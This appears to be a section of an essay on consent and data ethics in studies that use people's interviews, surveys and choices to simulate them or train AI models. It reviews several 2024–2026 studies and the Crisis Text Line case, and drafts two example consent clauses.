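Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked for much more personal material. In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults each spoke to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer asked for their life stories and about any arrests among their family and friends. Participants also answered surveys and played economic games for money, then repeated the surveys and games two weeks later. The researchers told them beforehand that the interviewer was an AI.

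To simulate a participant, the researchers put her transcript into a prompt and asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to answer new questions as she would. These are the results for questions from the General Social Survey:

| Method | Answers that matched the participant's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, gender and similar details | 60.4% |
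| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of these interviews, in which simulated people scored 85% when measured against people's own second answers. Always giving the most common answer would score 75% on that measure (59.3 divided by 79.5). The interviews clearly helped predict attitudes, but not choices in the economic games.

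This method makes withdrawal simple because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so deleting a participant's transcript ends the simulation of her. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' data, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. That is only 2.4 percentage points better than prompting Claude, and removing a participant's data from a fine-tuned model is difficult.

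The researchers could also have collected less data. When they randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A future study might get most of the benefit from a half-hour conversation.

The consent terms restrict the data to academic research, and Stanford University holds the data. This limit matters because three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They state that nobody will use the interviews or the simulations commercially. The limit doesn't cover what the researchers learned from the data, so Simile can interview new people in the same way.

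However, the AI interviewer ran on OpenAI's models, and prompts to Claude included the transcripts. Whether a promise of academic use can be honored therefore also depends on what data OpenAI and Anthropic are allowed to keep.

### An opt-out that came too late for training

*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a person's choices in one task help predict their choices in another. Psych-101 does not link the same person across experiments, so the researchers recruited 601 people in the United States through Prolific and gave each of them six of 12 tasks. They then trained a small language model first on Psych-101 and then on the new data.

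The model learned something about individuals. In tasks about risk and delay, its average penalty (lower is better) was 0.790 when it had seen the same person's choices in another task and 0.858 when it had seen someone else's. In tasks about categories and estimates, the difference was only 0.006.

Before publishing the data, the researchers let participants opt out, and ten did. The public dataset excludes those ten, but according to a footnote, all the experiments used data from all 601 participants. In the main test, the training set contained data from about 80% of participants, probably including about eight of the ten who opted out.

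This may be what the participants agreed to, since the choice was about public release. But someone who opts out could easily assume that her data will not be used to train the model either. Asano and colleagues could have offered the choice before training and left out all ten who opted out, which would have reduced their sample by less than 2%.

### A therapy model and its imitation patients

For *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the previous two years. Participants reported their diagnoses and treatment, and rated the importance of qualities such as empathy and respect for a patient's autonomy.

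The researchers used these answers indirectly to train a small language model. They turned 150 participants' answers into written profiles and set aside 100 for training. They then had the model write five replies to each of 2,379 messages from people seeking help on Reddit. For each message, GPT-5 simulated the patients in 50 of the 100 profiles and ranked the replies. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the replies that ranked highest.

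Each imitation patient judged about 1,190 messages that the real participant had never seen. If GPT-5 was wrong about what a participant would want, the trained model learned the mistake. Six clinicians checked a sample of the results and preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 ranked replies as the participants would have.

The main finding was a trade-off between empathy and safety. A model trained only for empathy won 93.6% of its comparisons with other models on empathy but 47.8% on safety. A model trained for both won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety.

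UCLA's ethics board waived signatures, so participants consented after reading an online information sheet. The researchers keep the survey answers and patient profiles private, and the profile printed in their paper has invented values. These precautions are sensible but leave two gaps. The prompts for GPT-5, a company's model, included the patient profiles, with diagnoses. The study's consent process also did not cover the Reddit users whose messages supplied the questions, because they were not participants.

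| Project | Pay | Who can get the data |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | £9 an hour, for about 70 minutes | Anyone |
| Interview study | $60 for the interview and first surveys, plus any winnings | Academic researchers can apply for survey answers; the interviews are unreleased |
| Cross-Centaur | £5, plus £3 for the 50 best performers on one task | Anyone, except for the ten people's data |
| UCLA therapy model | Prolific's standard rates for its users | Researchers with an institution, ethics training, and ethics approval or an exemption |

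### What people say they want

In *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg of Clemson University asked people which terms they would accept. They recruited 196 Americans through Prolific and analysed answers from 157 after removing careless responses. Each person read 12 short invitations to imaginary studies in which they would talk to a language model. The invitations varied in seven ways, giving 864 possible versions.

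People agreed to join 61.4% of the studies. In the χ² (chi-squared) column, higher numbers mean stronger evidence that a factor made a difference.

| What varied | Options | χ² | Effect on willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Name attached, partly anonymous, fully anonymous | 270.5 | About 40%, 60% and over 80% |
| Topic | Medical advice, film recommendations | 33.7 | Higher for films |
| Consent to later uses | None, notice, opt-out, opt-in | 18.7 | Lower with none; no significant differences among the rest |
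| Storage | 2 months, 4 years, indefinitely | 8.3 | Lower for indefinite storage than for 2 months |
| Model training | None, for accuracy, for personalisation | 6.6 | Higher for personalisation than for none |
| Access for later uses | Same researchers only, or also other researchers and industry partners | 1.0 | No significant overall effect |
| Who runs the model | National Science Foundation, OpenAI | 0.03 | No significant overall effect |

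Broader access made people less willing to join only when they could be identified or partly identified, although the abstract simply lists it among the things that reduced willingness. When the data were fully anonymous, broader access made people more willing to join, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Anonymity mattered far more than anything else, but it is also the hardest of these promises to keep. Support was highest for invitations in which nobody could trace a conversation back to the participant. Few researchers can honestly promise that for a conversation, or even for a long series of gambles. An accurate consent form would usually have to offer only partial anonymity, which had about 60% support.

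The favourable result for training also needs some caution, because the invitations described training as a way to make the model more accurate or better suited to the participant's needs. They did not mention memorisation, published weights or the difficulty of withdrawing. Fewer than half of the participants knew that companies train future models on people's conversations. Alzughbi and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have encouraged approval, and they warn ethics boards not to treat indifference as permission.

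The study also isn't evidence that people don't mind companies profiting from their data. It varied who ran the chatbot, but its option about access grouped industry partners with other researchers. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) cites a study in 12 European countries in which people generally distrusted commercial uses more than research.

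He also describes how Crisis Text Line, an American charity that lets people in distress text a counsellor, ignored that difference. It had said it would never share their messages with companies, but later licensed anonymised messages to Loris.ai, its for-profit subsidiary, to train AI for customer service. Its terms of service may have allowed this, but a former chair of its board admitted she had known nobody would read them. Three days after Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, the charity ended it and asked Loris.ai to delete the data.

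In 2023, Alzheimer Europe, a federation of patient associations, invited 29 people to discuss real consent forms, including one on sharing and reusing data. Some had dementia or milder cognitive problems, and others were carers. *Informed consent in dementia research* (Diaz, Birck and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants found the forms too long and thought some people would struggle to understand the sections on AI and data protection. "Honestly, I wouldn't read it all," one carer said. Another person complained that "sometimes you sign out of desperation" because there is too little time to consult family.

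### Would they really agree?

Saying yes to an imaginary study has no consequences, and Alzughbi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't capture real decisions. Real choices also depend heavily on how researchers ask. In Cross-Centaur, 98% of participants let the researchers publish their data when they had to object to prevent it. About 40% of myPersonality's users shared their Facebook profiles when they had to agree twice. The default probably explains much of that gap, but not all of it, because the data and the decade also differed.

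The 61.4% in the Clemson study is therefore a poor forecast of how many people would tick a consent box in a real study. The study is more useful for ranking the terms by how much they matter to people. If people care much more about anonymity than about who runs the chatbot when they judge hypothetical studies, they probably do in real ones too.

Researchers could run a better test at little expense. They could ask 1,000 people whether they would hypothetically let a laboratory train a model on their answers, then ask 1,000 real volunteers the same question and act on their replies. Groups of that size would probably be enough to detect a difference of six percentage points or more.

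### The case for a separate opt-in

*Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data* (Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous, 2026) proposes stricter rules for companies that offer therapy online. Some of these companies train AI on transcripts of therapy sessions and rely on terms of service for permission. A patient whose employer pays for the service may have to accept the terms or go without care.

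They first propose that regulators, health systems and those who pay for care require an opt-in for training that is separate from consent to treatment. The request would explain in plain language which data the company will use, what it will infer from them, what it is developing, and who will make money from it. They also propose giving patients real authority over these systems through seats on governance boards, audit panels and data ethics boards.

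Larrauri and colleagues base their argument on how vulnerable therapy patients are, so it doesn't automatically apply to academic studies. Those studies should still separate the decision to take part from the decision to allow AI training, so that a volunteer can join a memory experiment, receive full pay and still refuse AI training. American rules do not currently guarantee this. Patient-led boards make sense for a depression archive but seem excessive for a dataset of people's choices between £5 and a lottery, and it is hard to say which organisation would represent those people.

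### What could go wrong with opt-in

Letting participants opt in could bias the training data. Suppose half of 2,000 volunteers usually take a gamble and half usually avoid it. If 70% of the gamblers agree to training but only 50% of the cautious people do, the training set has 700 gamblers and 500 cautious people. A model trained on it would learn that about 58% of people usually take the gamble, when the true figure is 50%.

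The laboratory can correct much of this with weights, as pollsters do, because it knows how many people in each group refused. Each cautious person who agreed would count twice (1 ÷ 0.5) and each gambler 1.43 times (1 ÷ 0.7). Some bias will remain if the people who refused also differ in ways the study didn't measure.

Refusals also cost money, though not much in studies like these. If 60% of people agreed, Asano and colleagues would have needed about 1,000 participants to get 601 for training. At £5 each, plus Prolific's fee of a third of that, the extra 400 participants would have cost roughly £2,700 before bonuses.

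Consent fatigue is a more serious problem, since people already dislike long forms. Larrauri and colleagues favour dynamic consent, in which participants can change their choices online as new uses arise. That might suit a patient with a long-term interest in one archive, but someone who does 200 short studies a year would soon ignore the messages. They also mention meta consent, which lets people choose how researchers should ask them about future uses. The Clemson results suggest a simpler compromise for low-risk data, in which researchers ask once about training and then notify participants of new uses. People in that study were about as willing to join when promised notice as when given a right to refuse. But with 157 people, the study could have missed a modest difference, and participants wanted more control when their data were identifiable.

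The third difficulty is that nobody can describe every future use of a model. Larrauri and colleagues make this point, and it counts against their own opt-in, because people can't give informed consent to a use that nobody has thought of. A consent form can still rule out some uses, such as attempts to identify participants or sales to insurers, and name a board to decide on anything new.

Such a board needs veto power. Crisis Text Line had a committee of outside academics and ethicists to vet research proposals, but apparently did not consult them about Loris.ai. A veto also has little effect once the data or the model weights are public.

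### Two ways to ask

Suppose the researcher who ran Ana's gambling experiment is preparing a new one and has to choose between two consent clauses, both invented here. The first covers future research in general:

> We will remove your name and Prolific ID from your answers. We may then use your answers in future research, or share them with other researchers, without asking you again.

The second names AI training:

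> May we use your answers to train AI models that predict people's choices? You can take part and receive full pay whether you tick yes or no.
>
> We will remove your name and Prolific ID, but someone who knows you might still recognise your answers. Companies may use the data and the models to make products, and you will not receive any of the money. We will publish the trained models, and anyone will be able to copy and change them.
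>
> You can change your mind within 30 days, before we start training. After that, we can delete your answers from our own files and leave them out of future models. We cannot remove them from models we have already published or from copies that other people have made.
>
> ☐ Yes ☐ No

The first clause is shorter and easier to understand, and it resembles the notice that American rules require for identifiable data. But Ana can't tell from it whether "other researchers" includes a company's staff, or whether "research" includes building a product. She would probably picture another psychologist rereading her answers. She also can't refuse without leaving the study.

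The second clause answers those questions and gives her a real choice. The 30-day wait matters most, because data withdrawn before training can be removed completely and with almost no effort. Judging by the Clemson results, the sentence about recognition may put some people off, but leaving it out would gain their agreement by hiding a risk.

This wording still combines several decisions in one box. Ana might be happy to help a university but not a company, and she would have to refuse both. A second box could offer academic use only. The laboratory would then have to control access to those answers and to any model trained on them, since it can't stop companies from using a public download.

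The same problem arises if Ana ticks no. To respect her refusal, the laboratory has to keep her row out of both its own model and the public file, and share it only with researchers who sign an agreement not to use it for training. Colleagues who want to check the published result would have to sign that agreement to get the complete data.
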